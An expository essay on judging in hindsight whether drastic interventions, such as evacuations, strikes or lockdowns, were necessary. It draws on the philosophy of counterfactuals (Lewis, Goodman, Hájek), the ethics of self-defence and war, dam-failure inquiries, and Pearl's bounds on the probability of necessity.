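# Judging in hindsight whether a drastic intervention was necessary

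## What is asked when a drastic act is called unnecessary

A drastic intervention is an act whose harms are large, certain or irreversible, taken to bring about or prevent something very important. The standard example is the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Others include Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and the COVID-19 lockdowns. When the desired outcome follows, people tend to argue about whether the act was needed to achieve it. Both sides rely on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and no one can observe that alternative. Historians, philosophers, statisticians, judges and psychologists have worked on parts of this problem.

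Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions with the same word. A small invented case helps to keep the questions apart. A town of two thousand people lies below an old earth dam. After a week of rain an engineer finds a fresh crack and puts the chance of a breach in the next few days at one in five. The mayor orders everyone out. An elderly patient dies in the move, the shops lose a week's trade, and the dam holds. At the next council meeting someone stands up and calls the evacuation unnecessary. That complaint could be an answer to any of these:

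- Did the evacuation bring about the outcome?
- Would doing nothing have been enough?
- Would something milder have been enough, such as clearing only the streets by the river?
- Was it reasonable, on what the mayor knew that evening, to think that neither would do?

The mayor wanted nobody to drown. Nobody did, because the dam held, and the evacuation did nothing to hold it up. So the act did not bring about the outcome, and doing nothing would have been enough. These two findings don't always go together. Suppose that crews had also pumped the reservoir down overnight, and that the lower water saved the dam. Suppose too that a forgotten sluice upstream would otherwise have opened by itself at dawn and drained just as much water in time. Then the pumping saved the dam, even though doing nothing would also have been enough.

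"Necessary" has two senses in these disputes. An act has but-for necessity when the outcome would not have occurred without it. It has least-drastic necessity when no less drastic alternative open to the decision-makers at the time, including doing nothing, would have achieved the same end. Least-drastic necessity is the harder test to pass. If the dam breaks and the water reaches only the riverside streets, leaving the houses on the hill dry, the evacuation passes the but-for test because people in those streets would have drowned without it. It fails the least-drastic test because clearing those streets alone would have saved the same lives. A defender of the mayor who means the first sense and a critic who means the second can both be right.

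### What the mayor could have known

The question of what was reasonable that evening differs in kind from the other three. A fact-relative judgement assesses an act by how things really stood, while an evidence-relative judgement assesses it by what the decision-makers had reason to believe. The terms come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who also defined a belief-relative sense, based on what people actually believed, sensibly or not. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes and criticises his definitions. In the essay's example, a man throws a baby's candy into the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains poison. He has saved the child's life but still deserves criticism.

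The philosopher Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, describes three cases in which the facts and the defender's evidence give different answers about whether an act was necessary. In the first, a defender shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. In the second, a defender aims for the leg to spare his attacker's life but severs an artery and kills her. By a fluke, a shot to the head would not have killed her. In the third, a defender throws a grenade at an attacker who is standing beside a bystander, and by luck everyone survives. Judged by the facts, the two killings were unnecessary and the grenade was necessary, but judged by the evidence, the reverse is true.

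Lazar thinks the evidence-relative standard matters most for self-defence. His main argument is that when it is possible to shoot an attacker dead, it is almost always also possible to hit her in exactly the spot that would disable her without killing her. If that possibility were enough to make killing unnecessary, lethal defence would almost never be permissible. The argument carries over to other drastic acts, because a critic with enough hindsight can nearly always find a less drastic option that would have worked.

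The mayor's evacuation was unnecessary on the facts, but the one-in-five chance of a breach still justified it. In the reverse case, surveyors have just passed the dam as sound, and the mayor clears the town on an astrologer's word. The dam then fails because of a flaw that no survey could have found, and the water destroys every house within minutes. This evacuation was necessary in both senses, but the mayor had no good reason to order it.

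An act can also be necessary but unjustified because it does too much harm. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, an essay on the ethics of war, points out that a war may be the only way to achieve certain goods and still do harm out of all proportion to them. A war may also be proportionate but unnecessary, if diplomacy would have secured the same benefits. Lazar, by contrast, holds that a disproportionate harm cannot count as necessary if doing no harm was an option, because doing no harm is then a better alternative. The disagreement is partly about words. The definition of least-drastic necessity keeps the end fixed, so an act can meet it even when the end was not worth the harm.

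The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine raises a difficulty for evidence-relative judgement. It argues that nobody can work out what a person ought to do "given only" some limited set of facts, because whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the other facts. A child drowning in the pond in front of you is a reason to jump in, unless two more are drowning in the pond behind you. The essay's conclusion may be too sweeping, but it is a fair warning against judging a decision from one document. A memo reading "the dam may fail" does not settle what the mayor should have done, because the other documents the mayor had matter too. Hindsight bias also makes the one accurate warning look more conspicuous than it was.

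### Choices that come before the evidence

Two people can agree on every fact about the dam and still disagree about necessity because they describe the goal differently. If the goal was a sound dam, pumping might have achieved it. If the goal was a sound dam by Tuesday night, when the next storm was due, pumping was not an alternative, because it would have taken until Thursday. If the goal was to prevent all harm, even the evacuation failed, since the patient died. In a real example from Hurka, some governments sought a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait before the 1991 Gulf War, which would have required concessions to Iraq, for instance over disputed islands. Negotiation was a possible means if the goal was to get Iraqi troops out. But the United States and its closest allies also wanted to deter later aggressors, and a settlement that rewarded the invasion could not do that.

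Whether an act was necessary also depends on how broadly its goal is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* entry describes a defender who has time to save either Alice or Vicky. The defender can save Alice only by killing her attacker, but can scare off Vicky's attacker with a loud noise. Killing is therefore necessary if the goal is to save Alice, but not if it is to save a life.

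Alternatives usually differ both in their chance of achieving the end and in the harm they cause. Lazar considers a defender who can kill his attacker, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. A rule requiring the least harmful option with some chance of success would give no weight to the defender's life. A rule allowing him to take the option with the best odds would permit killing even to raise his chance from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar therefore rejects thresholds and compares the options in pairs, asking whether the extra risk that one option averts justifies the extra harm that it risks. Some invented figures for the dam show how this works.

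| Option | Drownings if the dam breaks | Expected drownings, breach chance 1 in 5 | Expected drownings, breach chance 1 in 50 | Expected deaths from the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear the riverside streets | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clear the whole town | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of a breach is one in five, clearing the whole town instead of only the riverside streets prevents 2 expected drownings and causes 0.6 extra deaths in the move, so the full evacuation passes. At one in fifty, it prevents 0.2 drownings for the same 0.6 deaths, and only the partial evacuation passes. If all deaths count equally and lost trade is left out, the full evacuation passes only when the chance of a breach is above 6 per cent. The council's whole disagreement could be about whether the engineer's estimate was any good.

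People must also decide which alternatives were available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rules out means that the defender lacks the skill to use, such as an expert karate chop, and means of which he has no evidence, such as a hidden trapdoor. People must then decide which alternative to compare the act with. Hurka imagines a war that kills 10,000 civilians but removes a dictator who would have killed 100,000, a net saving of 90,000 lives. That figure depends on what would have happened without the war. Hurka doubts that the comparison should always be with what the government would in fact have done, because a government that would otherwise have fought an even worse war could then use that plan to excuse the war it chose. He therefore compares the war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. This baseline is sensible for assigning blame but wrong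 for working out what the act changed, which depends on what would probably have happened otherwise, however discreditable.

Whether an act seems necessary also depends on how far back the judgment looks. In February 2017 the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California, the concrete chute that carries surplus water past the dam, began to break up. Erosion below a second, emergency spillway then led to the evacuation of more than 180,000 people, according to High Country News. The reservoir held. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of dam experts who investigated the incident, called the evacuation order a "necessary precaution". It is hard to disagree, given that on the afternoon of 12 February the erosion was advancing quickly towards the crest of the emergency spillway. But the events that made the evacuation necessary were avoidable. In the preceding days, managers had held back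 the flow down the damaged main chute, partly to keep the powerhouse from flooding, against the advice of engineers and geologists who had recognised how poor the rock was. The lake then rose over the emergency spillway for the first time. There had also been many missed chances to repair the chute over the preceding decades.

The period considered can also extend into the future. The spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in England collapsed during a flood in August 2019. In *Toddbrook Reservoir Independent Review Report*, Balmforth (2020) judged that the spillway might have survived that flood with consistent good maintenance, but was unlikely to survive the far larger flood it should have been designed for. So even if maintenance would have been enough that summer, rebuilding the spillway might still have been necessary over a longer period.

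### When nothing happens

Hindsight starts from what people did and what followed, which gives four combinations.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Acted** | Known: the danger was real and the act did not fully stop it. Unknown: how much worse it would have been without the act. | Known: the act and the safe outcome came together. Unknown: whether there was a danger, and whether the act removed it. |
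| **Did not act** | Known: the danger was real and doing nothing was not enough. Unknown: whether any course then open would have worked. | Known: doing nothing was enough this time. Unknown: how close the disaster came, and whether the luck will last. |

Most of the difficulty is in the top right cell. The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution leaves little visible harm, so the danger later seems to have been small. (This differs from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox", in which a measure that helps a whole population does little for each person in it.) But a useless precaution against a danger that never existed also leaves little visible harm. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* compares this to a man selling tiger repellent in New York City, who can point to the absence of tigers, and finds the same difficulty with the year 2000 bug, a flaw in the way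 computers stored dates.

People who feel safe after taking a precaution may be right. *Would Older Adults Perform Preventive Practices in the Post-COVID-19 Era*, a survey in China, found that people who felt less vulnerable took more precautions, and suggests that those who had protected themselves correctly saw their risk as lower. The mistake is to assume that the risk was just as low before the precaution. *Trust Is Gone*, an essay on public communication about AI risk, treats the preparedness paradox as almost always a communication problem. That seems too hopeful, because people selling useless precautions can explain the paradox too, so a good explanation doesn't help the public tell a good precaution from a useless one.

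Neglect can also look justified in hindsight. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes two hypothetical civilisations, one that detects and deflects asteroids and another that does nothing about them. Both judge their strategy a success as long as no asteroid hits. If one destroys the idle civilisation, nobody there is left to revise that judgement, so the only surviving records of neglect come from civilisations that were not hit. When a neglected dam fails, by contrast, survivors can hold an inquiry.

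How much we can learn from the absence of a disaster depends on whether the intervention changed the danger. An evacuation leaves the dam as it was, so the dam's survival is evidence about how dangerous the crack was, but only weak evidence, because even a dam with a one-in-five chance of failing holds four times in five. Someone who began evenly split between a one-in-five and a one-in-fifty estimate of failure should, after the dam has held, still give the one-in-five estimate about a 45 per cent chance of being right. Pumping changes the dam's chance of failing, so the dam's survival afterwards is even weaker evidence about whether it would have held without pumping.

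To tell a successful precaution from a useless one, people have to look beyond the outcome, and the obvious place to start is the danger itself. At Toddbrook, officials moved some 1,500 people out of Whaley Bridge and lowered the water, and the dam did not breach. Judging by the outcome alone, the danger might have been imaginary. But Balmforth estimated that the flood had carried off about 800 tonnes of the embankment from under the spillway. Damage on that scale shows that the danger was real, though not how close the dam was to failing.

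Comparison with similar cases helps with that, provided they really are similar. The Independent Forensic Team cited earlier spillways where water had cut deep into bare rock, including one at a large private dam that lost its reservoir. But the history of Oroville's own main chute would have misled anyone who relied on it. The chute carried about 160,000 cubic feet of water a second in 1997 and failed at about 52,500 in 2017, most likely because the slab and its supports had deteriorated in between. Partial failures are also informative, because people can count the harm that wasn't prevented. A commenter on *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* concluded that early action looks useful only when it is not very successful.

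Records from the time, such as the engineers' advice at Oroville, can show what the decision-makers had heard, from whom, and which alternatives they were considering. This helps in judging whether the choice was reasonable, but it is only indirect evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

The course not taken can only be modelled. Balmforth drew on a model of a milder, earlier step at Toddbrook, in which the operators opened the valves and diverted the inflow sooner. Less water would have gone down the spillway, but the flow would still have been substantial and the spillway might still have failed. His terms of reference excluded the emergency response, so the review did not consider whether the people of Whaley Bridge had needed to leave.

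## What makes a claim about an untaken course true

Every verdict that a drastic act was necessary depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the act. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such claims true, and this affects what each side in a dispute over necessity can hope to establish.

### Which facts stay fixed

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the example of a match to work on the problem. A dry, well-made match lies on a table and nobody scratches it. If someone had scratched it, it would have lit. We conclude this by combining the supposition that someone scratched the match with some known facts (it was dry and well made) and a general rule about how such matches behave.

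Chateaubriand (2011) points out that the same procedure also gives an absurd answer. We know that the match did not light. By the same procedure, keeping that fact and leaving out the dryness implies that if someone had scratched the match, it would not have been dry. Each fact used is true, and each is logically compatible with scratching the match.

Goodman argued that when we suppose the match was scratched, we may not also assume that it stayed unlit, because that would have been false if it had been scratched. He called the facts we may keep "cotenable" with the supposition. A fact is cotenable unless it would have been false had the supposition been true. As Chateaubriand notes, this definition is circular, because we must already know what would have happened to know which facts to keep.

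People judging in hindsight run into this problem with the outcome, the fact they know best. Suppose again that crews pumped down the reservoir behind the cracked dam overnight, and the dam held. Anyone who keeps that fact fixed while imagining a night without pumping will conclude that the pumping was unnecessary, but the pumping may be the reason the dam held. We can keep the same fact fixed when judging the evacuation, because evacuating the town did not affect the dam. So whether we may hold the outcome fixed depends on whether the act affected it, which is often what is in dispute.

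Two sentences about the Kennedy assassination, which Hájek (2014) discusses, show how easily the mistake happens. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is easy to accept, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, true only if there was something like a second gunman in waiting. Similarly, once the dam has held, it is safe to say that if the pumping didn't save it, something else did. But it isn't safe to say that something else would have saved it if the crews hadn't pumped, unless there was another safeguard, such as a forgotten sluice.

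### The closest possible world

The most influential answer to Goodman's problem comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. Hájek attacks this account in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, but he says philosophers agree on it to an unusual extent.

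The answer then depends on what counts as similar. The philosopher Kit Fine considered what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. We want to say that there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where the signal fails and life goes on is far more like ours than a world in ruins is, so the closest-world account seems to imply that pressing the button would have been harmless.

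Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by working through the case. He assumed that the button and the missiles worked perfectly, that nobody could stop the launch, and that the laws of nature were deterministic, meaning that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other. Nixon can then press the button only if the past was different all the way back or if something breaks our laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. He compared four kinds of world.

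| World where Nixon presses the button | Match with our past | Miracles | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missiles fly | Perfect until just before | One tiny one: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain | Nuclear holocaust |
| Nothing breaks the laws | None, even in the remote past | None | Nobody can say |
| The signal vanishes | Perfect until just before | Two tiny ones | No war, but fingerprints, memories and a click on a tape remain |
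| A perfect cover-up | Perfect until just before | One tiny one, then a vast and varied one | Everything is exactly as in our world again |

If the account is to give the right answer, the world where the missiles fly has to be the closest. Lewis therefore ranked the things that matter, in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied miracles.
2. Make the region of perfect match with our world as large as possible.
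3. Avoid even small miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

The first rule eliminates the cover-up world, and the second eliminates the lawful world because it never matches ours exactly. The world where the signal vanishes requires an extra small miracle and gains only a rough resemblance to ours, which counts for almost nothing. The remaining world is the one where the missiles launch.

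For a decision at a particular time, the ranking amounts to keeping the actual past until shortly before the decision, changing the decision with as little interference as possible, and letting events run on as they normally do. Historians have a similar guideline, the minimal-rewrite rule, under which a what-if scenario should change as little of the known past as possible.

Under the fourth rule of Lewis's ranking, a world does not count as closer to ours because it ends the same way, though the shared ending can make it seem closer. Critics of a drastic act often say that things would have come out the same without it. To support that claim, they have to point to causes that were already at work, such as the sluice in the pumping case. Defenders who say that everything would have collapsed without the act also have to point to causes already at work.

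Lewis says we should use what we already know about which would-claims are true to find the right kind of similarity, so his ranking doesn't come from an independent idea of similarity. His account is therefore poorly suited to settling cases where people disagree about what would have followed. Two historians who differ over whether a government would have surrendered will also differ over which world is closest. They can still use the account to start from the same past, and doing so would improve many arguments about necessity.

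### Reasoning backwards from the change

Lewis borrows another example from the philosopher Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help him.

This reasoning, called backtracking, goes from a change in the present to a different past, and then forward to a different result. Lewis thinks our usual practice excludes it. On that usual reading, the quarrel still happened, Jim has somehow swallowed his pride, and Jack refuses. Yet Lewis allows that some conversations call for backtracking, because claims about what would have happened are vague and context settles how to read them. He thinks it is right to say that Julius Caesar would have used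 the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults, though not both together.

Backtracking is most tempting when the alternative was out of character for the people in charge. Suppose the mayor lost a brother in an earlier flood and would never knowingly leave anyone below a cracked dam. A critic says the town could have waited until morning. Someone replies that the mayor would have waited only if the engineer had called the crack old and stable. That may well be true of the mayor, but the reply replaces a dangerous dam with a safe one, and waiting looks harmless only because of that change.

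The same move can make restraint look worse than it would have been. Someone might say that a warlike government would have held back only if it had been too weak to fight, and that a weak government would have lost everything. The disaster in this story comes from the weakness, which the speaker added, so we can't infer from it how the actual government would have fared if it had held back.

Whether a drastic intervention was necessary depends on what would have happened if the leaders had chosen a milder course, not on how likely they were to choose it. Otherwise, leaders could make any drastic act necessary by stubbornly refusing to consider anything milder. How likely they were to choose the milder course is still useful for predicting what similar leaders will do, and perhaps for deciding how much to blame them.

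Lewis's usual reading also has an awkward consequence, because a tiny miracle changes one decision and leaves the person as before. A mayor who uncharacteristically waits at eight o'clock is still frightened at nine, and will probably order an evacuation then. This matters little if the alternative was a single order, but a great deal if it required months of patience from impatient people. A negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, for example, would have depended on concessions from governments that wanted to deter later aggressors. To imagine it, we need either a string of small changes or different leaders from some earlier date, and different leaders might have faced a different crisis. We should be less confident in claims about alternatives of this kind than in claims about a single order.

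Supposing that someone had acted differently also means supposing some change to the immediate past. Lewis points out that if a match lay a foot from the striking surface right up to noon, nobody could have struck it at noon without making it cross that foot instantly. He therefore allows a short transition before the supposed change. To clear only the riverside streets at eight, somebody would have had to work out by half past seven which streets those were. The supposition can include that preparation, provided that it adds no other change to the past.

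### Would have and might have

So far the discussion has assumed that something definite would have followed from the alternative. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a long draft, Hájek denies this for nearly every case that people actually talk about. He starts with a story from Stalnaker in which someone runs off with a fair coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it. Tweedledee insists that it would have landed heads, and Tweedledum that it would have landed tails. Hájek says that if the toss is truly a matter of chance, both are wrong, because the coin might have landed either way and there is no further fact about which way it would have landed.

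His argument then spreads from coins to almost everything:

1. "If A had happened, C might not have happened" rules out "if A had happened, C would have happened".
2. If there was any chance of A happening without C, however small, then C might not have happened.
3. Nearly every ordinary would-claim leaves some such chance. Quantum mechanics gives even a person who jumps in the air a minute chance of not coming down.
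4. So nearly every ordinary would-claim is false.

Hájek argues that a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would have happened. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads, and that this is high enough to say it would land heads if tossed. If the coin were tossed a hundred million times, the same standard implies that the first toss would land heads, that the second would too, and so on to the last. Together, these claims imply that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and we should expect around a hundred tails, so the same standard also implies that the coin would not land heads every time. Raising the threshold doesn't remove this contradiction, because a longer run of tosses produces it again.

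Hájek argues that most would-claims are false even if determinism is true, because their suppositions are too vague. On his view, a single exception among the cases a supposition covers makes the whole claim false. He describes a fragile glass with one tiny tough spot on its base. "If someone had struck the glass, it would have broken" is false, because the blow might have landed on the tough spot. Similarly, "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false, and it stays false if Naples, Venice and Florence are added to the list.

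The second argument does more damage to claims of necessity, and it doesn't depend on exotic physics. The claim "If they had tried something milder, it would have failed" covers every milder option, tried at any time and with any degree of competence, so a single version that might have worked is enough to refute it.

### The replies

Some philosophers accept that improbable events have a chance of happening but place them in distant worlds. Lewis argued that a remarkable coincidence makes a world less like ours. Hájek answers with a coin that is wired to a doomsday machine but never tossed. If it were tossed, tails would destroy the world and heads would change nothing. The worlds where it lands heads are more like ours, so a simple similarity test implies that it would have landed heads if tossed, which is absurd for a coin whose outcome is a matter of chance. Lewis's fourth rule avoids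 this result only if rough similarity counts for nothing, and Lewis was not sure that it counts for nothing.

Others attack the first premise. On a view that Hájek traces to Stalnaker and Keith DeRose, "it might not have" means only "for all I know, it would not have". It can then be true together with "it would have", although nobody can sensibly assert both. Eagle (2007), in *'Might' Counterfactuals*, studies these sentences partly to defuse a version of the argument by John Hawthorne. A reply in the blog exchange *Kocurek on chance and would* also allows "it could have" and "it would not have" to both be true, and attributes the clash to the fact that they cannot both have a chance of 1. Hájek objects that the DeRose version leaves us unable to assert most would-claims, since we could never know they were true. That objection is fair for everyday speech but weaker for disputes over history,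 where people probably should assert fewer would-claims.

A popular reply is that the truth of such a claim depends on context. "If I jumped, I would come down" is then true in ordinary talk and becomes false only when someone brings up quantum mechanics. Hájek compares this with saying at a party that all the beer is in the fridge. If the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, the speaker can still insist that the earlier remark was true. With the jump, he thinks, the speaker has to take it back, because the chance of not coming down was there all along. Whoever is right about jumping, the appeal to context does little to help someone defend a drastic act, because an inquiry into whether anything else could have worked is where people bring up the less likely possibilities.

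Another view is that claims about what would have happened, when the outcome depends on chance, are neither true nor false. Hájek rejects this view, but observes that even if it were right, most of these claims would still not be true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on them.

Hájek argues that we get by with such claims because we are making rounding errors. "If I jumped, I would come down" is strictly false, but "I would very probably come down" is true, and the gap is so small that we can reasonably say the simpler thing. This seems the most useful idea in the debate for judging drastic acts, because it directs attention to the size of the error. The error is negligible for a jump, but someone who declares that an enemy would have fought on for another year may be rounding 70 per cent up to certainty, and an error that large matters whichever theory of meaning is correct.

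### Claims of necessity that survive

Julian Reiss, in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2009), argues that historians who ask what-if questions are looking for things that made a difference, which are not always causes in the philosopher's sense. The two differ in the pumping case, since the pumping was a cause but, with the forgotten sluice in reserve, made no difference. To call an act necessary in the but-for sense is to claim that it made a difference. Daniel Nolan, in *Why Historians (and Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* (2013), gives eight reasons why historians should care about counterfactuals, and holds that four of them stand even if nobody can tell which counterfactuals are true. Those four can't support a verdict that an act was necessary, because that verdict needs at least a probability for what would have happened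 without the act.

Hájek grants that a claim stating a probability can be true. His examples include "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have" and the claim that Al Gore would have improved his chances in the 2000 election by campaigning harder in Florida. "Probably, if they had waited, the town would have been safe" gives a probability that a would-claim is true, and on Hájek's view that probability may be close to zero when the outcome depends on chance. The better form puts "probably" in the second clause. "If they had waited, the town would probably have been safe" gives the probability of safety on the supposition that they waited.

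Even then, the supposition must be reasonably specific. The chance of heads depends on how a coin is tossed, and a coin flicked feebly an inch above the table may not have an even chance. Similarly, "if they had negotiated" has no definite chance of success until someone specifies who would have offered what, and by when. Hájek also suspects that free human acts have no objective chances. If he is right, there is no objective chance, high or low, that a cabinet would have surrendered in a given week. We can still say how strongly the evidence suggests that it would have, and in most historical disputes that is all anyone could mean by a probability.

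Counterfactuals can themselves supply some of that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals gives the example that if there had been intensive agriculture in the Americas before Columbus, it would have affected the environment in specific ways, and researchers find those effects in many watersheds. Here the counterfactual supports the conclusion that there really was intensive agriculture. The inference from the missing embankment at Toddbrook to a real danger has the same form.

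If it was a matter of chance whether the dam would breach, the claim "if everyone had stayed, nobody would have drowned" is too strong when judged from the evening of the decision. Hájek accepts claims that include the known result in the supposition, such as "if I had bet on heads, with the coin landing as it did, I would have won". The matching claim is that if everyone had stayed, with the dam holding as it did, no flood would have drowned them. This fact-relative verdict is consistent with the one-in-five risk, because only the verdict takes it as given that the dam held.

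A claim of least-drastic necessity also has to rule out every milder alternative, and confidence that each would have failed does not justify confidence that all would have. Suppose there were ten milder measures, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten depended on the same hidden fact, such as whether an enemy was already looking for a way out, it is only 10 per cent. So a defender of the intervention has to show more than that each measure would probably have failed. They also need to list the measures and give some account of what their success depended on. The probability of necessity, which statisticians define for the simpler comparison between an act and its absence, measures the but-for part of the claim.

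## Estimating the probability that an act was necessary

When somebody acted and the hoped-for outcome followed, the probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the act. One way to calculate it is to write a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that determine each one from others in the list. The exceptions are the background conditions, which the model doesn't explain and instead assigns probabilities.

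The cracked dam needs only three equations:

- The water stays high unless crews pump.
- The dam fails if the crack is fatal and the water is high.
- People drown if the dam fails while they are in the town.

Whether the crack is fatal is a background condition, and the chance that it is fatal is one in five. In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) sets out three steps for answering a what-if question with a model like this.

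1. **Abduction:** use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background conditions.
2. **Action:** delete whatever determined the act in the model, and set the act to its alternative.
3. **Prediction:** run the altered model forward.

Suppose the town evacuated, nobody pumped, and the dam held. Without pumping, the water stayed high, so a fatal crack would have brought the dam down. The probability that the crack was fatal therefore drops from one in five to zero. If we now change the model so that everyone stays, the dam still holds and nobody drowns, so the evacuation's probability of necessity is zero.

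Suppose instead that crews pumped and the dam held. In this model, a pumped dam holds whether or not the crack is fatal, so we learn nothing about the crack from the dam's survival, and the probability of a fatal crack stays at one in five. Without the pumping, the dam would have failed with that same probability, so the pumping's probability of necessity is 0.2.

This is a practical answer to Goodman's problem of which facts to keep fixed. We keep the background conditions, revised in light of what happened, and let everything that depends on the act change. Pearl prefers this to the closest-world account because it relies on mechanisms instead of an abstract idea of similarity. Deleting one equation serves the same purpose as Lewis's small miracle.

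Historians still have to supply the equations, and those who disagree about which world is closest will write different ones. But they can at least see which equation they disagree about.

### What frequencies can establish

When nobody knows the equations, frequencies from many similar cases can help estimate the probability that an act was necessary. They aren't enough on their own, because nobody can observe the same town both with and without pumping. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives the example of a player who guesses how a fair coin will land, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong. Guessing heads wins half the time and so does guessing tails, so the choice has no effect on average. Yet every winner would have lost by guessing differently. Players who rub a lucky charm before guessing also win half the time, as do players who don't, but rubbing the charm is never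 necessary for a win. The frequencies are the same in both examples, while the probability of necessity is 1 for the guess and 0 for the charm.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) shows how narrowly frequencies can bound the probability that an act was necessary. In a hypothetical large trial, a coin toss decides which threatened towns pump down their reservoirs. Disaster is avoided in 99 per cent of the towns that pump and 90 per cent of those that don't. Each town is one of four kinds, depending on whether it would avoid disaster if it pumped and whether it would if it didn't.

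| Kind of town | If crews pump | If nobody pumps | Number in every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by pumping | Dam holds | Dam fails | 9 to 10 |
| Safe anyway | Dam holds | Dam holds | 89 to 90 |
| Lost anyway | Dam fails | Dam fails | 0 to 1 |
| Ruined by pumping | Dam fails | Dam holds | 0 to 1 |

The trial doesn't show which kind any particular town is, but its totals imply that pumping saves nine or ten towns in a hundred. With pumping, one dam in a hundred fails, so pumping ruins at most one town. Pumping also raises the number of safe towns from 90 to 99, so it must save nine more towns than it ruins. If all hundred towns pumped, 99 dams would hold, and nine or ten of those would have failed without pumping. The probability of necessity is therefore between 9/99 and 10/99, or about 0.091 to 0.101.

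To write this as a general formula, let x stand for the act, x′ for its absence, y for the outcome people wanted (here, no disaster) and y′ for the disaster. P(y | x) is the share of cases with the act in which disaster is avoided, and P(y′ | x′) is the share of cases without the act in which disaster strikes. Writing PN for the probability of necessity, the bounds are:

[P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ P(y′ | x′) / P(y | x)

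If the left side is below 0, we replace it with 0, and if the right side is above 1, we replace it with 1. For the coin-guessing game, the formula correctly gives a range from 0 to 1, because the frequencies in that game are compatible with any probability that the act was necessary.

These bounds assume exogeneity, which means that whether a case gets the act has nothing to do with how it would turn out. Assigning the act by coin toss guarantees this. If we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the act never causes the disaster it is supposed to prevent, then pumping would ruin no towns and the probability of necessity would equal the lower bound, 0.091. Monotonicity isn't always a safe assumption, because lowering a reservoir too fast can make the wet face of an earth dam slide.

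The probability of sufficiency is, conversely, the chance that the act would have prevented disaster in a case where nobody acted and disaster followed. Under exogeneity, its lower bound has the same numerator, but the denominator is P(y′ | x′). Few towns in the trial need pumping, but it would save at least nine of the ten dams that fail without it, so the probability of sufficiency is between 0.9 and 1.

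### Unnecessary but worth doing

Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and the act causes a loss of 10, in any unit. Without the act, the expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. With it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 10 = 20. The act reduces the expected loss by 80, and it would be worth doing as long as the loss it caused was below 90. Yet a critic who says after a successful pumping that the dam would have held anyway will be right about nine times in ten.

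The upper bound shows why precautions are so often judged unnecessary in hindsight. When an act almost always works, P(y | x) is close to 1, so the probability of necessity cannot be much higher than the chance of disaster without the act. A reliable precaution against a one-in-a-hundred danger will turn out to have been unnecessary about 99 times in a hundred, however terrible the disaster would have been. "It was probably unnecessary" is therefore a weak criticism of a precaution against an unlikely disaster. Critics would do better to argue that the danger was smaller than people had reason to think, or that the act's drawbacks outweighed the reduction in risk.

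### When people choose where to act

Mayors are more likely to pump where the dam looks bad, so pumping is more likely to have been necessary than if they had chosen at random.

In another hundred towns like those in the trial, the mayors decide whether to pump. They pump in 20 towns, and all 20 dams hold. Two of the other 80 dams fail. We know from the trial that ten dams in a hundred would fail if nobody pumped. Two of those ten are in the unpumped towns, so the other eight must be in the 20 towns where crews pumped. The probability of necessity is therefore 8/20, or 0.4, about four times the figure from the trial alone. If the mayors had pumped where the cracks were harmless and not where they were dangerous, the probability would have been close to zero.

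Tian and Pearl's general bounds work the same way, combining experimental results with records of what people chose for themselves:

[P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)

The same limits of 0 and 1 apply. P(y) is the share of recorded cases that end well, P(x, y) is the share in which people acted and the case ended well, and P(x′, y′) is the share in which nobody acted and disaster followed. The expression do(x′) means that an experimenter prevents the act whatever the circumstances, so P(y | do(x′)) is the share of cases that would end well if nobody ever acted. Without exogeneity, the probability of necessity could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given experimental results alone or records alone.

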